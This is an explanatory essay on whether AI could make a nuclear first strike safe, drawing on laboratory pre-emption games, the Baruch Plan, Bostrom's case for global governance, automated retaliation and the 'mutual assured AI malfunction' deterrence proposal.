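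Many of the Soviet records that could settle the question are still closed, and the available evidence can support either view. Commanders may raise an alert because they expect an attack or because they are being careful during a rival's exercise. Some KGB officers reported signs of war preparations that they did not find alarming, because Moscow had asked for such reports.

Both accounts give sceptics some support. Either Soviet leaders were not very afraid, and the episode was not a near miss, or they were very afraid and still waited. But they could risk waiting because enough of their missiles would have survived an American attack to destroy the United States.

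### Games in which players can disarm each other

Laboratory experiments can create a situation that is rare in history, in which either side can disarm the other while losing little itself. Simunovic describes one such design in *The Preemptive Strike Game*. Two strangers sit at separate computers, each with a red button on the screen. If neither presses it before time runs out, both receive the highest possible payment. Whoever presses first loses a little money, while the other player loses more and can no longer press.

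In the original experiment, which Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi published in 2013, each player started with 1,500 yen. An attack cost the attacker 100 yen and the victim 1,000. Nobody could make money by attacking, but almost half of the players attacked. In another version, only one player in each pair could attack, so that player had nothing to fear. Only one of the 26 players in that position attacked, which is good evidence that players in the first version had attacked out of fear and not spite.

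The same researchers repeated the game with 176 Japanese students and lower stakes (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*). Each student started with 1,000 yen, and a victim lost 500. This time 34 students, or 19 percent, attacked. They had worried more than the others that their partner would press first, and only five of them said they would be more satisfied with a successful attack than with mutual restraint.

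A calculation suggests why the first game was more dangerous. Suppose the other player attacks with probability q and, if both attack, each is equally likely to be first. With the original stakes, a player can expect 1,500 − 1,000q yen from waiting and 1,400 − 450q yen from attacking, so attacking is better if q is above about 18 percent. With the lower stakes, the amounts are 1,000 − 500q and 900 − 200q, so attacking is better only if q is above 33 percent.

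Almost half of the players attacked in the first game, so those who attacked out of fear made the better choice. In the second game only 19 percent attacked, and waiting would have paid better on average. Simunovic writes that players had no reasonable expectation that the other player would want to attack. This is true if one looks only at the payments, but enough people were afraid in the first game to make the fear reasonable.

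Mifune and colleagues also tested whether people are more likely to attack an outsider. They grouped the students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Students attacked members of their own group and of the other group at the same rate, 19 percent. The researchers think aggression between groups usually needs a history of conflict, which would fit the evidence on established rivals. They could not explain why 30 percent of the men attacked but only 5 percent of the women, a difference that had not appeared in 2013.

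Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Preemptive Strikes* reports that players struck more often when the researchers raised their risk of being attacked, partly because the higher risk made them less hopeful. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players earn money over many rounds. In any round, either player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all earnings so far, most later income and the power to strike back. They found no pure nastiness among the players, but a strong fear that others would be nasty. According to Abbink and colleagues, as many as 80 percent of players struck in this game, although trust could also build up between players and prevent strikes.

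Abbink, Dong and Huang added an arms race. In each of 12 rounds, players earned money and could pay one Australian dollar for a "rocket". A player with more rockets could pay 1.50 dollars to strike and ruin the other without retaliation. If the two had equal numbers, a strike ruined both. The researchers ran four versions with different pairs of students.

| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck |
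|---|---|
| Players can see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45 percent) |
| Players cannot see each other's rockets | 3 of 29 (10 percent) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70 percent) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, and the two can trade | 7 of 26 (27 percent) |

In the version where players could see each other's rockets, both players in 12 pairs bought one every round, stayed level to the end and never struck. In the other 17 pairs one player got ahead, and 13 of these pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the lead appeared. The players chose how many rockets to buy, so the pairs that stayed level may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the results are close to what Schelling would have expected, because players usually struck when they could do so safely, even though it cost them money, and held back when striking would have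 destroyed them too.

When rockets were hidden, 16 pairs became unequal and none of them fought. The player who was ahead could have struck safely but did not know it, and that doubt was enough to prevent an attack.

A large lead also seems to have been safer than a small one. In the version where one player started ahead, 15 of the 21 strikes happened when the players were half a rocket apart. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. This agrees with Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument that a much stronger side has less to fear from waiting.

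These games show that fear can make people attack when they have nothing to gain, but not how often governments would do so. The players in the rocket game were students who earned about 31.50 Australian dollars on average. A leader would have to order the deaths of millions of people, which should make attacking harder, but would also risk losing a whole country by waiting. Leaders can also talk to each other and consult advisers, unlike the players in the red-button game.

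### What deterrence may have hidden

The low number of pre-emptive wars is reassuring only if the conditions that produced it continue. Since both superpowers acquired a second-strike capability, their leaders have known that attacking the other with nuclear weapons would probably be suicidal. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of what they would have done if an attack had been safe. Similarly, someone who saw only the 12 pairs in the rocket game that stayed level might conclude that people do not strike first out of fear.

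Betts's argument for patience relies on deterrence. He points out that the threat of retaliation held back the Soviet Union and China, though many people in the early Cold War doubted it would. This supports waiting when a state can retaliate, but it gives much less guidance to a state that expects to lose that ability, because waiting could then destroy it.

The losses from fighting also seem to matter for preventive war. In a laboratory game about a rising and a declining power, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that such wars almost disappeared when fighting brought heavy losses and the rising side made a generous enough offer. A safe first strike would reduce those losses for the attacker.

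Some of the restraints sceptics describe, such as moral objections to attacking, do not depend on retaliation. Leaders might fear their allies' reaction, or hope that the rival would change, as China did. They would also have to trust a plan that nobody could fully test without launching the disarming strike itself. This doubt might deter an attacker, but the intended victim could not safely count on it.

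## Whether AI could make a nuclear first strike safe

Much of leaders' restraint has depended on their rivals' ability to retaliate. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describes three ways AI might help an attacker remove that ability. The attacker could find and destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons, disable the command systems that carry the order to fire back, or shoot down the missiles that survive. She and Sam Winter-Levy discussed these methods in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that produces a podcast.

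An attacker could combine these methods, so none of them would have to work perfectly. A cyberattack that delayed the order to retaliate would give the attacker more time to hunt for launchers, and interceptors would have to stop only the remaining missiles.

### Accuracy, sensors and smaller arsenals

Well before AI reached its present abilities, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that retaliatory forces were becoming easier to destroy. They made the case in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) and in a shorter policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. States have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and owning a great many, and Lieber and Press argued that all three protections were getting weaker.

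The change is clearest for hardened silos. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying one. By 2017 Lieber and Press put the chance at about 90 percent, because missiles had become much more accurate. If each shot is independent, an attacker needed 49 warheads in 1985 and two in 2017 for a 99 percent chance of destroying a single silo.

Hiding still worked better than hardening, but sensors were improving. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. By 2017 the United States had better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and could get their data to commanders much faster. The large cuts in nuclear arsenals since the Cold War had also left an attacker with fewer targets.

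Submarines have been vulnerable before. Lieber and Press write that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. The American admiral whom Bostrom quotes made a similar claim, and felt he could do "something quite serious" to these submarines at very short notice.

Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. The submarines were noisy, and to reach the open ocean they had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But he thinks the American advantage never came close to making a first strike safe.

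The Soviet experience is also weak evidence about American submarines, which were quieter and had direct access to two oceans. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think the American submarine force was in danger. Lieber and Press themselves expected that the most powerful countries could keep their forces safe, but that countries with small arsenals would struggle to. Their evidence therefore suggests more that powerful countries could disarm weaker ones than that every nuclear power could disarm every other.

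### What a wide lead in AI might add

Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI already makes it possible to track targets that rely on moving and hiding, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to American car insurers' phone apps, which let an insurer combine location and speed data into a pattern of behaviour and tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Armies can similarly combine data from satellites, drones, cameras and hacked phones.

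Tracking a missile crew is harder than the comparison suggests, because the driver has agreed to install the app, while the crew will do all it can to avoid being followed. Bracken also expects any advantage to be short-lived, because rivals will copy or counter each improvement.

Pimpale (2026) makes a more detailed argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks disarming a major nuclear power has always been physically possible but far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles will always win. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. If one country had a long lead in AI, only that country would get these savings.

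Pimpale describes what such a country might build. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and satellites that measure depth with pulses of light might find even stationary submarines within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. The radar satellites could also look for mobile launchers, while tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit shot down any missiles that survived to be launched.

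He adds that very accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads, which might cut a first strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands. If so, the technology would also weaken the moral objection to attacking, a restraint that does not depend on retaliation.

The weak point in this argument is the size of the savings. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration, sales and legal work take another 21 to 22 percent. If AI made all of that work free, total costs would fall by roughly half to two-thirds. For a tenfold cut, production costs would also have to fall by two-thirds or more. Pimpale thinks some of these costs would fall, because production includes a lot of engineering work and expensive components often contain cheap parts.

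Even a tenfold cut would only bring his $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile. In his example of a winning defence, the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold cut.

### Oceans, decoys and deep bunkers

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI will help an attacker but will probably not make a first strike safe. They accept that AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. But modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater, and increased shipping is making the oceans noisier.

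They are especially doubtful about underwater drones, which Pimpale considers the only way to follow a submarine continuously. Most have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them, and some would have to operate in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least another 20 years.

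Mobile launchers are a more promising target for AI. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China has paraded many of its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training a system. AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. But the defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys, or move its launchers at night and under cloud. Many of these measures are cheap and need no advanced technology, so a country well behind in AI could still use them.

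Missile defence has to work very fast. A missile fired from Russia or China travels at up to 20 times the speed of sound and reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, and the defender might face hundreds at once, along with decoys. AI could help to tell decoys from warheads, but it would need reliable data on what the decoys look like. A rival can hide that data, or falsify it by changing how its missiles behave in tests. A rival could also avoid the defences altogether with a weapon such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing and that is meant to travel thousands of miles.

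AI may matter most in attacks on command systems, which are also the hardest targets to assess from outside. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground, where even a direct hit might not destroy them. A cyberattack might get around these defences, but the attacker would probably need to stay inside the rival's network for a long time. If the rival found the intruder, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was beginning.

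Cutting off a country's leaders may not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens if they judge that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. It may contain an order to fire back.

The strongest part of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case is that nobody can rehearse the attack. A navy can practise following one submarine, but not sinking all of them while other forces destroy every silo and launcher. Testing a cyberattack on the real network could look like the start of a war. Simulations would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of some of its rival's most closely guarded secrets.

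### How many warheads would survive

A calculation shows how reliable such an attack would have to be. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and the attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all 300 is then the chance of destroying one, raised to the power of 300.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
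|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 30 | Practically zero |
| 99 percent | 3 | 5 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.3 | 74 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 0.03 | 97 percent |

At 99 percent, the attacker would almost certainly face some retaliation. At 99.9 percent, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one warhead survived.

The table also shows why missile defence could matter even if it could never stop a full-scale attack. Suppose the first strike destroys 99 percent of the warheads and interceptors stop nine out of ten of the rest. Each warhead then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, so the chance of escaping retaliation rises from 5 to 74 percent.

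The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, which survive or are destroyed together. If the 300 warheads were on three submarines with 100 each, and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of sinking each submarine, three warheads would still survive on average. But the chance that none survived would rise to 97 percent, and in the other 3 percent of cases at least 100 would survive. Grouping the warheads this way makes complete success much more likely but failure much more disastrous.

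One mistake could also affect many weapons at once. If there is a one-in-ten chance that some warheads would escape because the rival has a kind of decoy the attacker doesn't know about, the chance of complete success is at most 90 percent, however good the attacker's aim. The attacker has no good way to estimate this risk, because the decoy might only be discovered in a real attack.

A first strike could still count as safe if a few warheads survived and the attacker was willing to accept the damage. Winter-Levy says specialists disagree about this. Most academics think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the result would be so devastating that destroying the rest would hardly matter.

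American policy has long been based on a different view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Lieber and Press have some sympathy with it. They think being able to destroy enemy weapons could be invaluable if deterrence failed, although it might also provoke arms races.

Better sensors cannot settle how much damage is unacceptable, because that is a political judgment. The evidence from past crises supports the academics, at least for presidents who had a choice. In 1961 Kennedy's commanders faced a Soviet force much smaller than Russia's is today, yet the prospect of a few surviving weapons was still enough to make a first strike unattractive. A president who thought war was coming anyway might judge differently, because waiting would mean suffering the full attack.

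Lalwani also doubts that a president would trust an AI system to have found every Chinese nuclear weapon. To act on its results, the president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads based on something nobody had been able to test.

The reward for success is also less certain than some writers on AI assume. They expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Winter-Levy replies that the United States lost to both North Vietnam and the Taliban despite overwhelming technological superiority. Those wars show that a superior army can fail to control a country, but they are weaker evidence of how a disarmed state would respond to nuclear threats.

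### If one side pulls ahead quickly

Most of these objections assume that the defender has time to respond. Some AI researchers expect a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from below human ability to far beyond it within weeks or months. Winter-Levy says that what matters is whether one state turns AI progress into a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. If it does, a first strike could look possible for a time, and both sides might know that the opportunity would not last.

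Rivals would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors and could begin to respond, but they might not notice that an American AI system had become much better at interpreting data the United States already collected. Such a secret improvement could therefore open a more dangerous gap than a large building programme.

Winter-Levy thinks armed forces would need time to test a new system and change their plans, even if the technology arrived overnight. He also mentions an argument by Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, that some of the problems may be too hard for any computer to solve, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. He and Lalwani accept that a fast takeoff could change their conclusion, and they want governments to take that possibility seriously even if it seems unlikely.

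### How fear of a safe first strike can be dangerous by itself

Because a secret advance is hard to rule out, a government may act to protect weapons that are not vulnerable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that the risks countries take with AI in their nuclear forces depend on both technological progress and their beliefs about it. Pimpale also expects AI to change what nuclear powers do before anyone has built the systems he describes.

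The defender's most obvious response is to build more weapons. If an attacker can destroy each warhead with 99 percent probability, doubling a force from 300 warheads to 600 raises the average number of survivors from three to six and cuts the chance that none survives from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent. But the rival may see the larger force as preparation for a first strike. Pimpale adds that if AI makes the attacker's weapons cheap enough, each new silo will cost more to build than to destroy.

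Launching on warning is quicker and cheaper, and an attacker gains little by hitting silos that are already empty. But the policy raises the risk of starting a war over a false alarm, the same trade-off that Schelling found in warning systems. Leaders could also have very little time to decide. Pimpale estimates that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

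AI might help officers interpret warnings, but it could also mislead them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov decided his warning system was wrong. An officer who had learned to rely on a system that was nearly always right might find it harder to make that decision.

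Other precautions also carry risks. Launchers that drive faster are harder to hit but more likely to crash. Submarines and launchers that send fewer signals are harder to find but also harder for their own government to control. A state that fears for its command system may let junior officers launch without orders from the top, which protects its ability to retaliate but gives more people the power to start a war by mistake.

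### Automated retaliation

A state could go further and let a machine make part of the decision. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. Winter-Levy says it was designed to trigger retaliation automatically. But Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that it monitored for signs of a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-level official. In their account, a person still made the final decision, which is a safeguard against a faulty sensor.

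A system like this could give leaders less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because they would be sure that retaliation would follow even if they were killed. But it might mistake an accident or a communications failure for an attack, with little time for anyone to correct the error. The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own version.

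Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state might also use automation to threaten others. They gave British MPs and members of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when a computer would carry it out automatically. The scenario was imaginary, but the result suggests that a government could gain leverage by giving up control, and might therefore be tempted to do so even if its retaliatory forces were safe.

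The United States has shown little sign so far that it is about to automate a nuclear launch. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Defense Department, which is more interested in planning, intelligence and office work. The department does use AI to help protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack. The Arms Control Association's account is more alarming. It describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into nuclear command. Both accounts could be right if the militaries are mostly racing to use AI to analyse information, not to decide whether to fire.

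In November 2024 China and the United States publicly agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. The Arms Control Association points out that governments have no agreed definition of human control and no way to hold one another to it. A person who has a few minutes to approve a machine's recommendation may technically be in control but have little chance to question it.

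### Arsenals, missile defence and treaties in late 2026

Nuclear powers are already enlarging or improving their forces, for reasons that go well beyond AI. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that there were 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and Russia and the United States held 83 percent of those. Missiles and aircraft carried about 4,012 warheads, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert.

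China's arsenal is growing fastest. SIPRI puts it at about 620 warheads and reports that China has loaded hundreds of missiles into three large silo fields in the north. By 2030, China could have as many long-range land-based missiles as Russia or the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a projection of around 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035. China may keep only a few warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime, so a surprise attack could catch most of its warheads in storage. That vulnerability would give China a reason to want more weapons and faster warning, whatever its ambitions.

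President Trump announced Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defence system, in May 2025. SIPRI cites an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. The system is still far from being able to stop a large attack. Its first large-scale tests mainly checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) notes that the vast constellation of orbiting weapons the system would need does not yet exist.

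DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported that work on Golden Dome was continuing in November with money the government had already committed. But a former defence official warned the same month that the project might not outlast Trump's presidency (Waterman, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, 2026).

Golden Dome's stated aims are also limited. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a defence against attacks on US leaders and attacks by rogue states. A rival might still plan for a more ambitious version, since it would need years to respond to one. Russia is already developing weapons to get around missile defences, including nuclear-powered cruise missiles and underwater drones.

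Governments also have fewer ways to check whether their fears are justified than they had a year ago. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits while the two sides negotiated a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Britain and France have stopped publishing the size of their arsenals.

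Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. No arms-control negotiations had begun by early December.

The Trump administration wants China to join any new treaty. China objects that its 620 warheads put it on a different level from Russia and the United States, which each have more than 5,000, including retired weapons (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026).

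Another difficulty, which Lieber and Press identified in 2017, is that a treaty limiting warheads but not sensors, interceptors or accurate conventional weapons gives an attacker fewer targets and just as many ways to hit them. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each warhead, cutting a force from 300 to 100 raises the chance of destroying them all from 5 to 37 percent.

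## The case for inspection or threats instead of trust

Under an arms-control treaty, each government has to rely on what its rival will do later. Some writers argue that when a decisive weapon may be coming, suspicion may never fall far enough for that, so something other than trust has to hold states back. It could be an authority strong enough to inspect states and overrule them, or a standing threat by each rival to wreck the other's most dangerous projects.

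### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

In 2006, Robert Powell traced pre-emptive and preventive wars to the same mechanism. He argued that bargaining breaks down when power is about to shift quickly and by a large amount, because the state losing power cannot count on its rival to honour today's terms.

Suppose two equal states share something that yields 1 this year and 9 over all the years after. A war now would give the winner the whole 10. Each side has an even chance of winning and loses 1 by fighting, whatever the outcome. War is therefore worth 4 to each state and an even split is worth 5, so both prefer the split.

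If one of them will have an unbeatable weapon next year, it can take everything from then on, so the most it can credibly offer its rival is this year's 1. The rival can get 4 by fighting today, so it attacks. Both would have done better with the even split, which the state due to get the weapon may have fully meant to respect.

A smaller shift leaves room for a bargain. If the declining state would still have a 45 percent chance of winning a war next year, it could count on about 3 from the later years. Adding the 1 from this year would bring its total to just over 4, which is enough to keep the peace.

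The prospect of a more damaging war also helps prevent an attack. If each side lost 4.5 by fighting, war today would be worth only 0.5, and even the doomed state would do better to wait and take its 1. Nuclear retaliation can discourage preventive attacks in this way. A preventive attack on a nuclear power is not a safe first strike, because the attacker has to act before the decisive weapon is ready, while its rival can still hit back.

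Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, applies the problem to artificial superintelligence, a system that outperforms people in every strategically important field. Suppose the United States is about to build one and expects it to bring a decisive strategic advantage. The US government could promise not to use that advantage to overthrow the Chinese government. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything that would make the promise binding, because the usual forms of international pressure would no longer work on the United States. China would also remember that Washington has sometimes sought to replace governments it thought were challenging its core interests.

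Delaney mentions that the United States might be able to bind its future governments by training its AI never to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a new AI without that rule. He thinks Washington may be reluctant to accept such a tight constraint. China would also need to check that the rule existed and worked, which would probably require close access to the United States' most sensitive system.

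A state with a decisive advantage might still choose not to use it. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which would let the United States get what it wanted while losing almost nothing. With only a decisive advantage, a confrontation could divert resources from rapid economic growth and sacrifice trade with China. It would also put some American cities at risk if part of the Chinese arsenal survived. These are real reasons for restraint, but the Chinese government's survival would depend on American leaders continuing to find them persuasive.

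### Bostrom's case for global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a world from a technology that would otherwise devastate it: restrict technological development, narrow the range of human motives, police individuals extremely effectively, or govern the world effectively. He thinks only effective global governance is a reliable protection against the safe first strike.

Bostrom argues that stopping technology altogether would require an end to invention almost everywhere, which is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. One state's caution may achieve little while its rivals carry on. Better policing does not help much, because here the state itself is the danger. The bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Better surveillance might make treaties easier to verify, but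 Bostrom thinks it could just as plausibly make this kind of danger worse.

With effective global governance, he writes, the solution becomes "trivial": forbid every state to use the technology destructively. A world authority could order all nuclear weapons dismantled and send inspectors with whatever powers they needed to stop anyone rebuilding them. Or it could keep its own nuclear arsenal to protect against a state that cheated, since ten hidden bombs that matter little when rivals have thousands would give the cheat a monopoly in a disarmed world.

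The solution is "trivial" only once the authority exists. Bostrom defines such an authority as a capacity to ensure cooperation even where states have very strong incentives to break an agreement or refuse to join one, so any institution that fits the definition has already solved the problem. The difficulty is getting states that fear each other to create it.

His argument requires only an authority that can prevent disasters such as great-power war and races to build weapons of mass destruction, not a full world government. The authority could leave states alone on most other matters. He adds that one superpower could in theory play this part if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. But other states could see that dominance as something they had to prevent, so trying to gain it might start the war it was meant to avoid.

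Bostrom concedes that global governance could have serious drawbacks. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. The world would also lose some useful competition between states. People might feel that such a remote institution had no right to rule them, and it could become sluggish or drift from the public interest. Bostrom counts the possibility of a technology like the safe first strike as one more reason for global governance, but he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

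Bostrom doubts that waiting until a dangerous technology is in sight would leave enough time to build the institutions to control it. Both superpowers managed only limited disarmament, even though they lived for decades with the risk of annihilation and could have saved more than $10 trillion by getting rid of their nuclear weapons. A greater danger might have produced a greater will to cooperate, but he calls that possibility "rather shaky ground" on which to rest the fate of civilization. States also have a stronger reason to stay out of an agreement, or to cheat on it, when a weapon gives an advantage to whoever uses it first.

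Negotiations are slow as well. Governments have to be persuaded, agree on terms and set up institutions to carry them out, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. There could be very little time between a danger becoming obvious and controls having to be in place. Bostrom thinks controls could even be needed before the danger is obvious, if people can deny it until it is too late. He therefore wants states to build ways of settling disputes while relations are fairly calm.

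### The Baruch Plan

States tried to negotiate international control and inspection of atomic energy at the start of the nuclear age. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all atomic activity that could lead to weapons, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

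The plan drew on a report by a group under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The group had concluded that inspection alone would not be enough, because a country with its own uranium plants could quickly turn them to making bombs. If an international body ran the plants, any country's attempt to build its own plant would be a warning. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them.

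Five days later Andrei Gromyko, then the Soviet representative at the United Nations, proposed the opposite order. A treaty would first ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months. Governments would work out the system of control separately.

Each government proposed that the other take the first risk, and neither could bind itself to keep its own half of the bargain. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had the only atomic bombs, and would have to trust Washington to give them up later. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its bombs and then have to trust Moscow to accept effective controls.

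Soviet leaders also did not want foreigners inspecting their closed society or managing part of its economy, and they valued their veto in the United Nations, where the United States could usually count on a majority. They were working on their own bomb. The United States kept making bombs and tested two at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks. In December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet consent, and it went no further.

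Bostrom notes that most of the scientists who had built the bomb favoured proposals of this kind, but by then they had little say in policy. Historians still debate whether either government would have honoured such a deal. If Stalin was determined to have a bomb whatever the terms, the failure shows more about him than about international control. The failure still supports Bostrom's worry about delay, because in 1946 only one state had the weapon and very few plants could make it, so a later attempt would have had far more to dismantle.

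Similar ideas have returned with AI. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes an international organization that would hold most of the computing power needed for the most advanced AI in a few secure facilities. Advanced chips would play the part that uranium played in Baruch's plan. Few companies can make them, which could help inspectors keep count. To get states to join, the proposal builds on a plan for rivals to threaten each other's AI projects, rather than relying on goodwill.

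### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They argued that a state close to a monopoly on superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore disable the project before finding out which would happen, perhaps by hacking it to spoil the AI's training or, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres.

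If every state expected this, none would openly seek dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. Their strategy also includes keeping advanced chips away from dangerous actors and staying competitive in AI.

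Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after it is attacked, whereas under MAIM it acts before its rival has done it any harm, which makes every act of sabotage a preventive attack. The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, rather than on each side constantly threatening to go first.

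Delaney reduces the case for MAIM to three premises. He treats the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur, although the roles could be reversed. Russia might have more reason than China to attack because it cannot otherwise compete.

Delaney starts with the premise that China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. A small lead could grow quickly once AI took over AI research, and Chinese spies would probably see this happening. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and even an early superintelligence might fail to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon. He puts the chance that the premise holds at about 70 percent.

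The argument also assumes that China will act if it expects to be disempowered. Delaney counts this premise as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months. The attacks could escalate from cyberattacks to hiring criminals to cut cables, assassinating leading researchers and firing missiles at data centres. The most extreme option is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which would damage electronics across the United States. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

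China might hold back because it feared retaliation, or because it thought it could catch up by stealing American models. It would also have no obvious moment to act, since the United States could expand its projects gradually. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. NATO has no exact rule for when it will shoot down a Russian aircraft that enters its airspace, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew NATO would do nothing. He puts the probability of this premise at about 60 percent.

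Finally, for the threat to work, the United States must back down. Its voters would probably care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China might offer to slow its own AI work in return. But American hawks could treat any concession as surrender. Washington might also think China was bluffing, since many of China's past "final warnings" came to nothing, or the United States might move its AI work underground. Delaney again puts the chance that it backs down at about 60 percent.

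Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months.

| What happens, on Delaney's estimates | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30 percent |
| China expects it but does not carry out effective attacks | 28 percent |
| China attacks and the United States does not back down | 17 percent |
| China attacks and the United States backs down | 25 percent |

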